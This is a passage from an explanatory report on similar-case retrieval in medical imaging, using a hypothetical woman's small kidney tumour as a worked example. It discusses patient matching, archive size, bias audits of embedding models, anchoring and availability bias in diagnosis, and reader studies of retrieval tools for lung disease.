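Doctors don't apply these factors uniformly. *Current controversies with active surveillance management of small renal masses* (2026) reports that doctors vary considerably in how often they use surveillance, partly because they lack standard criteria for choosing patients. An archive from one hospital will therefore reflect the habits of that hospital's doctors as well as the needs of its patients.

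### Whether a treatment would work as well

A treatment can be suitable for two people but help one more than the other. The full European guideline, EAU (2026), contains several likely examples, most based on weak evidence.

Cryoablation destroys a tumour by freezing it. In a series of 308 patients, tumours came back at the treated site in 7.7% of those with tumours of 4 cm or smaller and 34.5% of those with tumours between 4 and 7 cm. The risk of progression rose by 32% with each extra centimetre. These figures alone don't establish that size is an effect modifier for cryoablation, because patients with larger tumours tend to do worse whatever doctors do. To show that size changes the effect of freezing, researchers have to compare freezing with another treatment in both small and large tumours, and find that the difference in outcomes between the treatments depends on tumour size.

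One analysis in the guideline linked cryoablation of tumours between 4 and 7 cm to 2.5 times the risk of death from kidney cancer, compared with removing part of the kidney. For smaller tumours, the guideline's panel found the studies comparing ablation with surgery too poor to support a conclusion and called for a randomised trial. The panel still advises against routine cryoablation above 4 cm, and against radiofrequency ablation, which uses heat, above 3 cm. Tumour type may also matter. In a study of tumours between 4 and 7 cm, radiofrequency ablation appeared to do worse than surgery for clear cell cancer but not for other kidney cancers.

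Age may modify the effect of surgery. In population studies of tumours under 4 cm, fewer patients died of kidney cancer after an operation than without one, but analyses of people over 75 did not find the same benefit. This may be because older patients often die of something else before a slow-growing tumour can harm them. The comparison is confounded, though, because the patients who went without surgery were older and probably frailer than those who had it.

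The guideline's most useful comparison for the woman comes from a registry of people with small kidney tumours. In one analysis of 224 people aged 60 or younger, 68 chose surveillance, and 13 of them later had treatment over a median of 4.9 years. Among those whose tumours initially measured 2 cm or less, 15% switched from surveillance to treatment, compared with 33% of those whose tumours measured between 2 and 4 cm. Nobody in the analysis died of kidney cancer. At seven years, 94% of those treated at once and 91% of those under surveillance were alive, a difference that could be due to chance. This was not a trial, because the patients chose for themselves. Still, the 68 people under surveillance resemble her in age and tumour size and faced the same decision, so they are a better guide to what might happen if she waits than anyone on her list.

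### Filters, weights and warnings

A developer can remove mismatched patients before the ranking, lower their scores, or leave them on the list with a warning.

Removing patients who don't match is the oldest of these ideas. In the early 2000s, the European MammoGrid project set out to link breast X-ray collections across hospitals. In *Resolving Clinicians Queries Across a Grids Infrastructure*, Estrella, del Frate and colleagues give an example of what a radiologist might mean by "find similar cases". The search would return women within three years of the patient's age who had a similar number of children, at similar times in their lives, and whose images also matched hers. The radiologist would then read the women's personal details and choose the best four before opening any images. The software was still being built, and its test database was to hold only several hundred mammograms,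 so criteria this narrow would often have left very few women to choose from.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a system with strict matching that runs offline and is meant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. A clinician can save a language model's assessment of a patient, correcting it if necessary. When a later patient has the same symptoms, age group, sex and duration of illness, the software offers the saved assessment, labelled with its date and origin. If nothing matches, the clinician runs the model again, so strict matching delays the answer by only a minute or so. Walusimbi and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests without the saved cases, so nobody yet knows whether this matching improves diagnosis.

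If patients were matched by age group and one group ran from 40 to 59, a woman of 40 would match someone of 59 but not someone of 39. MammoGrid avoids this problem by using a three-year window centred on the patient's own age.

Fixed limits on size can mislead in a similar way. Kobayashi, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Sketch-based Medical Image Retrieval*, built a search in which the user draws the tumour on a template scan. When scoring the results for gliomas, a type of brain tumour, they counted an image as a match only if the tumour's largest diameter was within 2 cm of the intended size, and the tumour was in the intended lobe and took up contrast dye in the intended way. They did not use these criteria to filter the results. Applied to the woman's list, the 2 cm limit would exclude all three men and keep both women, but it would also allow a 4 cm kidney tumour, nearly twice as wide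 as hers. A limit that suits large brain tumours is loose for a small kidney tumour, and a limit proportional to tumour size might work better.

Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage search that applies a filter before learned similarity, but they don't want to rely on the filter alone. According to the University of Michigan, part of the appeal of learned similarity is that it can find patients whom "rigid structured filters" overlook. Deciding what to filter on is difficult. For example, the Stanford filter on cancer type and spread would not separate the woman from the three men if their cancers had not spread either.

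A less strict method is to lower the similarity scores of mismatched patients. For example, the woman's hospital could subtract 0.01 from a patient's score for every ten years' difference in age, for every centimetre's difference in tumour width, and for a difference in sex.

| Case | Original score | Penalty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (man, 68, 5.4 cm) | 0.93 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| 2 (man, 71, 4.9 cm) | 0.92 | 0.068 | 0.852 |
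| 3 (man, 63, 6.1 cm) | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.838 |
| 4 (woman, 66, 3.0 cm) | 0.90 | 0.034 | 0.866 |
| 5 (woman, 44, 2.3 cm) | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.875 |

With the penalties applied, the 44-year-old woman with the benign tumour moves from last place to first. If the penalties are halved, the 68-year-old man returns to the top and she drops to fourth. Nothing in the archive shows which penalty is right, and a doctor who sees only the adjusted score can't tell how much of it comes from the scan. A close enough image match can also outweigh any difference in age.

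A warning keeps every case at its original rank and lists the differences next to it, such as "27 years older, other sex, tumour 3.3 cm wider". This suits characteristics whose importance is disputed, as with sex in the Korean and Dutch series. Its weakness is that the doctor has to decide how much to discount each case, usually in a hurry.

A filter is right when a past patient could not have had the treatment under discussion, because the doctors can learn nothing about the treatment from that patient. If the difference changes how likely a disease is, the software would do better to show the starting probability for patients like the woman separately, using as large a group as possible. Weights are the hardest of the three approaches to defend, because they build a clinical judgement into a number that nobody on the ward can inspect.

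### How quickly an archive shrinks

Every filter reduces the number of matching cases. Suppose the woman's hospital and its neighbours have pooled their records, which cover 2,000 kidney tumours. Her doctors add requirements one at a time. The share of patients who meet each one is invented for this example.

| Requirement | Share kept | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Any kidney tumour | – | 2,000 |
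| Female | 50% | 1,000 |
| Within ten years of her age | 30% | 300 |
| Tumour within 1 cm of hers | 25% | 75 |
| Similar kidney function | 20% | 15 |
| At least five years of follow-up | 40% | 6 |

Each requirement is reasonable, but together they exclude 99.7% of the archive. The first two shares are probably too high. Bex and colleagues put the peak incidence of kidney cancer between ages 60 and 70 and the ratio of men to women at three to two, so a real archive would contain fewer women aged about 41.

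Six patients are too few to support a choice between treatments. If they were divided equally among surveillance, partial removal and whole removal, each group would have two patients. Even if all six had the same treatment and none had a recurrence, the true recurrence rate could plausibly be as high as 39%, because at that rate six patients would all avoid recurrence about one time in twenty. If none of 75 patients had a recurrence, that upper limit would fall to about 4%.

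The search would still return five of these six patients, and the list would look as reliable as one drawn from 2,000. Showing how many patients were left after each filter would take one line of the display and would let the doctors see how few there were to choose from.

They could then relax the requirements, starting with the one least relevant to the question. For a choice between surveillance and surgery, they could sensibly stop matching on sex first, since the guideline doesn't use it for that decision. If the other shares stayed the same, that would leave 12 cases. Dropping the tumour size requirement as well would leave 48, but most of those patients' tumours would differ in size from hers in a way known to affect treatment.

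A larger archive solves the problem more directly. Epic Cosmos, the pooled collection behind Epic's tools, covers 310 million patients and 2,336 hospitals. If an archive held 200,000 kidney tumours and the same share of patients passed each filter, 600 people would remain. But pooling brings back the differences between hospitals. Jeong and colleagues estimated that moving a patient to a hospital with a higher benign rate would typically multiply the odds of a benign result by 1.76. A pooled search should therefore also show which hospital each case came from.

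### Missing ages and missing audits

Filters can only use recorded information. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, tested radiologists and a model on scans from ten datasets in four countries. The study did not test retrieval, but a large archive would also contain scans pooled from many places. Age was available for 47.1% of the 1,109 patients in the test set, and sex for 51.7%.

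A search that required a known age would exclude more than half of those patients. One that let unknown ages through would include them without checking their age or warning the doctor. If each of the woman's six remaining cases had a 47% chance of having an age on file, requiring one would leave about three. The safest display puts patients without a recorded age in a separate group marked "age unknown", so that doctors can see how much of the list they make up.

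The test set also included 31 children with gliomas. An adult case is a serious mismatch for a child, and a search without access to patients' ages can't prevent such matches.

Very few audits have measured how often such things happen. The closest thing to an audit is in *MedImageInsight* (2024), which describes a general embedding model for medical images. The developers classified X-rays by their nearest neighbours and reported the results separately by sex and by age. They scored each model by the area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Averaged over several findings, BiomedCLIP scored 82.3% for female and 78.5% for male patients, and RAD-DINO, another embedding model, scored 84.8% and 83.1%.

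The test included 610 patients between 61 and 80 but only 164 aged 20 or under and 99 over 80, so the results for the youngest and oldest are the least certain. It also measured only whether the neighbours led to the right finding, so a model could score well while matching every child to an adult.

Other evidence comes from classifiers, which label an image without retrieving similar cases. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model did better on male patients in all three datasets that recorded sex, the reverse of the pattern in the nearest-neighbour test. It did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were scarcer in the training data. If embeddings have the same weakness, a 41-year-old is near the edge of the age range where they work best, but nobody has shown that they do, and kidney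 scans differ from chest X-rays.

Race has been studied more. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 classifiers built on 13 publicly available encoders, the models that turn images into embeddings. Of these classifiers, 117 read chest X-rays from two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. Within each hospital, none of the 117 differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked images with a finding above images without it. But when every group had the same cut-off for calling a finding present, 107 of the classifiers had significantly different false-alarm rates between groups in one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital, 54 did, with a median gap of 6.

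That result is mildly reassuring because similar-case retrieval is mostly ranking. But some systems also use cut-offs. For example, the brain-tumour search by Iglesias and colleagues looks only among tumours when confidence is above 90%. If confidence runs higher in one group than in another, a shared cut-off could match healthy people from that group only with tumour cases. No published audit appears to have checked a retrieval system for this.

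No one appears to have published a study of patients harmed because a search returned cases of the wrong age, sex or ethnicity, or even a count of how often searches match children to adults. The argument that such mismatches are dangerous rests on the arithmetic, the guidelines and the behaviour of classifiers. It is a good argument, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how large the danger is.

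A hospital could measure part of this problem from its own archive. For example, it could run a search for each past patient who was a woman under 50, then record the ages, sexes and tumour sizes of the top five results and how many shared her diagnosis. It could also count how often these women appear in other patients' results. Kobayashi and colleagues found a substantial number of images that were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other image in the collection, which they call "isolated samples". If younger women's cases were isolated in the kidney archive, the search would rarely retrieve them for new patients who were also younger women.

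## How one earlier case can pull a diagnosis

A retrieved case can match the woman in age, sex and tumour size and still mislead her doctors if they give it too much weight. Anchoring means giving an early piece of information more weight than it deserves. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 as starting from the first value one meets and adjusting too little from it.

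The first value a doctor sees can act as an anchor even if it is irrelevant. To test for pure anchoring, Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, suggest including remarks such as "you are the 47th patient today". A similarity score might have the same effect. The 0.93 beside case 1 looks like a probability but isn't one, and a radiologist who has just read it could estimate a higher chance of cancer than if the software had shown no score.

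### Anchoring and four similar errors

If the doctor gives the diagnosis on the screen and it is wrong, anchoring is only one possible explanation.

| Bias | What goes wrong | How a displayed case could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An early piece of information has more weight than it deserves | The radiologist sees a cancer case first, and her estimate stays too close to it |
| Availability bias | A diagnosis seems more likely because an example comes easily to mind | She remembers the case, perhaps while reading another patient's scan the next day |
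| Confirmation bias | The doctor looks for evidence that supports a diagnosis and discounts the rest | The case makes her think of cancer, and she then reads unclear patches on the scan as signs of it |
| Automation bias | The doctor accepts a machine's suggestion without enough checking | She treats the top case's diagnosis as the software's answer |
| Premature closure | The doctor decides before considering all the information | The top case fits so well that she never opens the other four |

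Several of these effects can happen in sequence. A case might raise the radiologist's first estimate and then direct what she looks for. Unlike the others, availability bias works through memory, so a retrieved case could affect patients for whom nobody ran a search.

Martínez and Martínez argue that researchers often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias. They were responding to an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which physicians' diagnoses shifted when the patient suggested a serious disease. Martínez and Martínez accept the result but doubt that it shows anchoring. The suggestion may have brought the disease to mind, after which the physicians looked mainly for evidence to support it. The experimenters had not asked what the physicians suspected beforehand, so nobody can tell whether anchoring or confirmation bias caused the shift.

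One proposed experiment would have five groups. Two groups would receive a neutral cue, such as the name of the referring clinic, and two would receive a suggested diagnosis. In each pair, one group would write down its own ideas before the cue and the other afterwards. The fifth group would receive no cue. If a neutral cue shifts the diagnosis, confirmation bias is an unlikely explanation, because the cue doesn't point to any disease. The researchers could also record which tests each doctor orders. A doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggested diagnosis is showing confirmation bias.

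This proposal comes from an opinion article and would need some changes to suit retrieval, because a retrieved case comes with a diagnosis and so is never a neutral cue. Its baseline requirement still applies, and the woman's radiologist could meet it by recording her own estimate before she sees the list.

The right remedy depends on which bias is affecting the doctor. A short delay or a second reference point may be enough to counter anchoring, but confirmation bias usually takes more effort, such as looking for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. Anchors can also be useful. Martínez and Martínez cite research in which doctors who started from a disease's true frequency made more accurate estimates. That is a reason for the software to show the starting probability for patients like the woman before it shows any cases.

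### When moving towards a case is right

A past patient who resembles the current one is evidence, and a doctor who ignores it also makes a mistake. Bias means moving further than the evidence warrants, which is hard to establish. When an experiment on availability bias appeared in 2010, Steven Pauker and John Wong of Tufts Medical Center wrote that it left unanswered "how to identify when a heuristic, such as availability, becomes a bias", as Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) reported. (A heuristic is a mental shortcut.)

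A hospital could in principle calculate how much a list of similar cases should change a diagnosis. Suppose a radiologist reads a woman's scan and puts the chance of cancer at 40%, because parts of it look benign. She then opens the list of five similar cases that the system has retrieved, and four are cancers. When the hospital tested the system on past patients, it retrieved at least four cancers for 90% of those who had cancer and 60% of those who didn't. Such a list is therefore 1.5 times as common for patients with cancer as for those without it.

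odds of cancer after the list = (40 to 60) × 1.5 = 60 to 60

That is a probability of 50%. If the radiologist moves to 60%, she has moved twice as far as she should. But suppose a better search at another hospital returned such a list for only 40% of the patients with benign tumours. The ratio would be 2.25 and the odds 90 to 60, so 60% would be correct. Whether the same shift is biased therefore depends on how often the search returns such a list for patients with benign tumours.

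Even these calculations probably overstate the list's value as evidence, because the software worked from the same scan that the radiologist had already read. If the list only reflects features she has taken into account, it adds nothing, and she should stay at 40%. To find out whether it adds anything, the hospital would have to measure the ratio among patients whose scans its radiologists had also rated at about 40%. She also can't treat the four cancers as separate pieces of evidence, since one model picked them all for much the same features.

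### Experiments with a remembered case

Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by choosing an earlier case that is bound to mislead. Participants see it, move on to new patients, and make more mistakes if they are still thinking of it. In all these experiments, participants had to remember the earlier case themselves, without software retrieving it or displaying it beside the new one.

Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, gave 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents (qualified doctors training in that specialty) a lesson in reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each recording in the lesson came with a short account of the patient. The participants then read new recordings, some with a patient account that resembled an earlier one although the correct diagnosis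 was different.

Silvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam devised a procedure that later experiments copied. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 internal medicine residents judged whether the diagnoses given for six written cases were right. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly. Four of these resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses.

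Reading about a disease may be enough to sway a later diagnosis. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in a seemingly unrelated study, they diagnosed cases that resembled one disease or the other.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to prevent the effect. They had 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals spend two hours comparing easily confused diseases. Some residents studied causes of chronic diarrhoea and others causes of jaundice. A week later, each resident saw one case of either inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis, then diagnosed new cases, three resembling each disease.

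| Participants | Accuracy without a similar earlier case | Accuracy after a similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Residents reading electrocardiograms | 46% | 23% |
| Second-year residents, Rotterdam | 55% | 39% |
| First-year residents, Rotterdam | 36% | 51% |
| Residents who read a Wikipedia entry | 70% | 56% |
| Brazilian residents, diseases they had not studied | 36% | 24% |
| Brazilian residents, diseases they had studied | 41% | 40% |

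The students in the electrocardiogram experiment did equally well with and without a similar earlier case.

The paper on the Brazilian trial emphasises a larger drop, from 41% to 24%, among residents whose training had not covered the disease they were later shown. But the 41% is their score on the diseases they had studied, so the gap includes the benefit of training. When training is held constant, as in the table, the loss is 12 percentage points without training and almost none with it.

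*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) combines the Rotterdam result with the Wikipedia experiment and reports that a look-alike lowered residents' accuracy by 15 points on average. Its Rotterdam figures, however, match those of the second-year residents alone. The first-year residents were more accurate after a look-alike, by almost as much as the second-years were less accurate, so the average for all 36 hardly changed. With 18 people in each group, either pattern could partly be luck. The stronger sign of a pull is that the second-year residents gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it.

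When the residents in that experiment went back over the look-alike cases and reviewed the findings systematically, the second-years' score rose from 39% to 51% and the first-years' from 51% to 58%. But *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever by Li and colleagues in which reflection failed to correct some of the errors.

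All of these experiments used similar cases with the wrong diagnosis, so they could measure only the harm a similar case can do. Retrieved cases will often have the right diagnosis, so a doctor who relies on resemblance might be less accurate in every one of these experiments but still be more accurate over a month of ordinary patients.

### Weak and null results

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, randomly assigned 62 medical residents in Rotterdam to one of two sets of earlier cases. They then counted how many of four new cases each resident diagnosed as the earlier disease the case resembled. The average was 0.66 cases for residents who had seen those diseases and 0.56 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

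The researchers also tested how well the residents knew the findings that separate similar diseases, allowing at most two seconds per answer, and split them in half by score. After a look-alike, the less knowledgeable half made this error 0.97 times on average and the more knowledgeable half 0.35 times. This large difference doesn't show that the earlier cases caused the errors, because the less knowledgeable half still made the error 0.61 times without a look-alike, and the increase to 0.97 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study randomized only which cases the residents saw, so the more knowledgeable half may have been better diagnosticians in other ways.

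The largest of these experiments found no effect. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma, Mamede and colleagues (2021) used the 2010 procedure with 117 residents at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents gave the earlier case's diagnosis about as often whether or not they had seen that case.

*The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of more than 100 medical students, emergency medicine residents and senior emergency physicians. The test cases were deliberately ambiguous, each with five features of one disease and five of another, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Participants had earlier checked the diagnosis of a clear case of one of the two diseases, in a patient who resembled the later one on seven personal characteristics.

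If the earlier case influenced their judgement, participants who had seen the first disease should have chosen it more often. They chose it 36% of the time, the same rate as participants who had seen the second disease, compared with 47% for those who had seen no related case. The paper reports no significant difference across the conditions (p = 0.28), but the accompanying test statistic would normally give a p-value far below 0.05, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Even so, the identical 36% rates are hard to reconcile with a strong influence from the earlier case.

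When Monteiro and colleagues accepted either of the two plausible diagnoses, a related earlier case helped the students, who were right between 84% and 94% of the time with one and 73% of the time without. Seeing one disease apparently reminded them of the other. Residents and senior physicians were right about 98% of the time with or without a related case, so they had almost no room to improve.

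The experiments show that a single earlier case can mislead doctors, but not reliably. The clearest drops in diagnostic accuracy come from small groups of residents working on cases that researchers chose to be confusing.

### Whether experience protects

The electrocardiogram and 2010 experiments suggest that a little experience makes doctors more vulnerable to being misled by an earlier case. In the electrocardiogram experiment the residents lost accuracy but the students didn't, and in the 2010 experiment only the second-years did, not the first-years. One explanation is that beginners work through the findings one by one, while more experienced doctors recognise a familiar pattern and are sometimes wrong. But in the Monteiro experiment neither residents nor senior physicians were affected, and in the Brazilian trial two hours of relevant study removed most of the loss in accuracy.

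These results are consistent if years of practice and knowledge of a particular disease have different effects. Practice gives a doctor more patients to be reminded of, while knowing which findings separate two diseases gives the doctor a way to reject the reminder. The woman's radiologist may have read thousands of scans but few from women of 41 with small tumours. That general experience might make case 1 feel familiar without helping the radiologist see why it doesn't apply.

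Schmidt, Norman and colleagues, in *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), reviewed 43 experiments on this and other kinds of context. They suggest, as a hypothesis they say still needs testing, that the first diagnosis to come to mind has an exceptional influence on which information a doctor gathers next and how they interpret it. That would be closer to confirmation bias than to anchoring.

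An earlier image can also affect what a radiologist sees. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, recruited 15 radiologists, 13 of whom finished. A blurred shape appeared over part of a mammogram for half a second, and the radiologist then adjusted another shape to match it. On average, the answers shifted 13% of the way towards the shape in the previous image. This effect appeared only when the two shapes were alike and close together on the screen, and it faded over time. Untrained students showed a similar effect.

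Matching shapes is very different from diagnosing cancer, but the effect occurs when similar images appear in quick succession, as they do in retrieval software. Placing the retrieved scan to one side of the patient's own scan might weaken the effect.

A displayed case could influence the diagnosis less than a remembered one, because the radiologist can compare the two scans side by side and check each feature, which nobody in the memory experiments could do. But it could also have more influence, because retrieval software presents the earlier case as relevant, whereas the experimenters disguised any connection between the earlier and later cases.

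### Measuring the pull

When a doctor's judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moved it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose again that the woman's radiologist starts with a 40% estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologist sees that four of the five retrieved cases were cancer, treats this as advice that the chance is 80%, and settles on 60%.

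(60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 20 / 40 = 0.5

The weight is 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. If she had reacted against the list and gone down to 30%, the weight would be −0.25. If she had started at 80%, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

The weight measures how far an estimate moved, but it isn't enough on its own to judge whether the move was justified. A weight of 0.5 was correct in the hospital with the better search, but too high in the hospital where the list warranted a move from 40% to 50%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25.

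Doctors seem to give substantial weight to advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) showed general practitioners descriptions of fictional patients, along with results from a real cancer-risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave equal weight to the calculator and their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated the probability that patients with advanced cancer would soon die. They gave an average weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician.

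### Pathologists and a tumour-cell estimate

The most detailed recent experiment on anchoring and automation bias comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. Twenty-five of the experts were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

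Each expert first judged 20 images alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, not a simulated one. Its cell detections were highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest.

The experts' estimates were more accurate on average when they used the AI than when they worked alone. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

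To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted estimates that were on the correct side of the cut-off in the first round but moved to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%. In another 29, the estimate moved from the wrong side to the correct side when the AI was correct. At this cut-off, the experts followed the AI into more errors than it helped them correct, even though their average error fell.

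Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. There were 19 in each condition, and the average error in these cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

For anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. They also used a version of the weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1:

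reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). This version of the measure ignores direction, so the radiologist who went down from 40% to 30% after advice of 80% would score 10 / (50 + 10), or 0.17, as if she had moved slightly towards the advice.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The statistical model predicts that someone with over 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower on reliance than someone with under five, although only two participants had under five years' experience. Experts who had been more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

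The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the model when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues regard the 0.30 as evidence that people can't fully disregard poor advice. But the experts didn't know which advice was poor, and even a somewhat less accurate second opinion should get some weight. If an adviser is independent and just as accurate, the best weight is about one half, so the overall weight of 0.44 doesn't in itself show that the experts moved too far toward the AI's estimates.

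The design probably also exaggerates the AI's influence, because there was no control group that made both estimates without it. People give somewhat different answers when they judge the same image twice, so some of the 38 estimates might have crossed the cut-off anyway. A second look also tends to correct the worst first estimates. Since the AI's estimates were often near the truth, the experts would have seemed to move towards them even without seeing them. This could also explain some of the increase under time pressure, when first estimates were less accurate.

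The advice in this experiment was a number, not a past patient. The screen also showed example images to explain the AI's reasoning and marked the cells it had detected, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test their effects separately. A number gives everyone the same advice, but radiologists might read the woman's list differently. One might count four cancers and estimate an 80% chance of cancer, while another might notice that the patient closest to her in age and tumour size had a benign tumour. Reader studies of retrieval tools, in which clinicians see actual past cases, test more directly how such a list affects a diagnosis.

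## What happens when clinicians are shown retrieved cases

Most reader studies of similar-case retrieval concern interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 disorders that inflame or scar the lungs and often look alike on a CT scan. Average accuracy rose in all the lung studies described here, by between 2 and 55 percentage points. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in what readers could use besides the retrieved cases.

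### Retrieval against no help

The largest gains come from two German studies of Similar Patient Search, a Siemens Healthineers product. A radiologist outlines an abnormal patch of lung, and the software lists the diseases whose archived images look most like it. Each disease comes with example scans and a reference text from the medical publisher Thieme.

In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues in Erlangen had three final-year medical students and three radiology residents diagnose 50 scans without help, then again two months later with the software. Readers could name up to three diseases per scan, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. The students' accuracy rose from 30% to 85% and the residents' from 61% to 93%.

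The Essen study, *AI co-pilot*, followed a similar plan with five residents, 50 scans and a gap of at least three months. On average, the residents had the right disease among their answers for about 9 scans without the software and about 17 with it, though one improved by only one scan. The software added 45 seconds per scan overall but only 13 seconds in the second half of the session, when the residents were used to it.

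Neither study gave readers anything to consult in the first round. In ordinary work, a resident stuck on a rare disease opens a textbook or website, and the Siemens software has a textbook built in. Some of the gain may therefore come from the reference text, and the studies can't show how much. The Erlangen team also picked only patients whose diseases were in the archive, so the search always had a chance of finding the right answer. Siemens employed one of the Erlangen authors, and the Essen authors included employees of both Siemens and Thieme.

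A later test of the same product found much less improvement. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) let two residents at Emory University in Atlanta use any other source they liked throughout. The abstract reports that accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.302), and the two figures come from different sets of 14 scans. On the same 14 scans, the two residents together were right in 10 of 28 readings without the software and, six weeks later, in 13 of 28 with it. With only two readers, this difference could easily be due to chance.

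Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, tested a different system in South Korea. Eight readers with varying experience diagnosed 80 scans, then diagnosed them again two weeks later while shown the three most similar scans and their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and agreement between readers (kappa) rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Coreline Soft, a medical software company, states in *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT* that the system used the company's algorithm for measuring lung texture.

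The archive held 288 patients with only four diseases, and the 80 test patients came from it. One example from the study, reproduced by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, was a 62-year-old man with nonspecific interstitial pneumonia. Four of the eight readers first diagnosed either a smoking-related lung disease or chronic hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic reaction to something inhaled. All three retrieved scans had the correct diagnosis, and all four readers switched to it. But the archive had no cases of smoking-related disease, so the search could not have returned one. If a reader gave up that diagnosis because no retrieved case had it, the improvement depended partly on which diseases the researchers had included in the archive. The same reasoning would then have led to a wrong diagnosis for a patient who did have a smoking-related disease.

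### Retrieval against books and websites

Two studies made the harder comparison, between ordinary reference sources and the same sources plus a search.

In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype search tool from contextflow, a Viennese company that employed some of them. When a radiologist marked a patch of lung on a scan, the tool found similar patches and linked the pattern to a list of possible diseases and to Radiopaedia, a free reference site. Four residents and four more senior radiologists each read 27 chest scans with their usual books and websites. Between 9 and 15 months later, they read 27 different scans with the tool available as well.

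The paper's main results are a 31.3% reduction in reading time and a "trend" towards better accuracy, from 34.7% to 42.2% (p = 0.083). The accuracy figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. The paper also gives the results for every reading:

| | Readings | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the search, looked nothing up | 121 | 52.9% | 186 s |
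| Without the search, looked something up | 95 | 34.7% | 398 s |
| **Without the search, all** | **216** | **44.9%** | **279 s** |
| With the search, looked nothing up | 60 | 58.3% | 115 s |
| With the search, looked something up | 154 | 42.2% | 264 s |
| **With the search, all** | **214** | **46.7%** | **222 s** |

With the search, radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.4 points on scans where they looked nothing up and by 7.5 points on scans where they looked something up, but by only 1.8 points overall. This is possible because the search made looking things up easier, so radiologists did it for more scans. Before, they probably looked things up only for the hardest scans. With the search, they also looked things up for moderately difficult scans. Moving these scans into the looked-up group raised that group's average accuracy, and it also raised the other group's average by leaving only the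 easiest scans there.

The same shift affects the estimate of time saved. The 31.3% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up, but the search itself changed how often they did so. Without that adjustment, the average time fell by 20%. That is still a useful saving, but some of it may be due to the radiologists having about a year's more experience by the second round.

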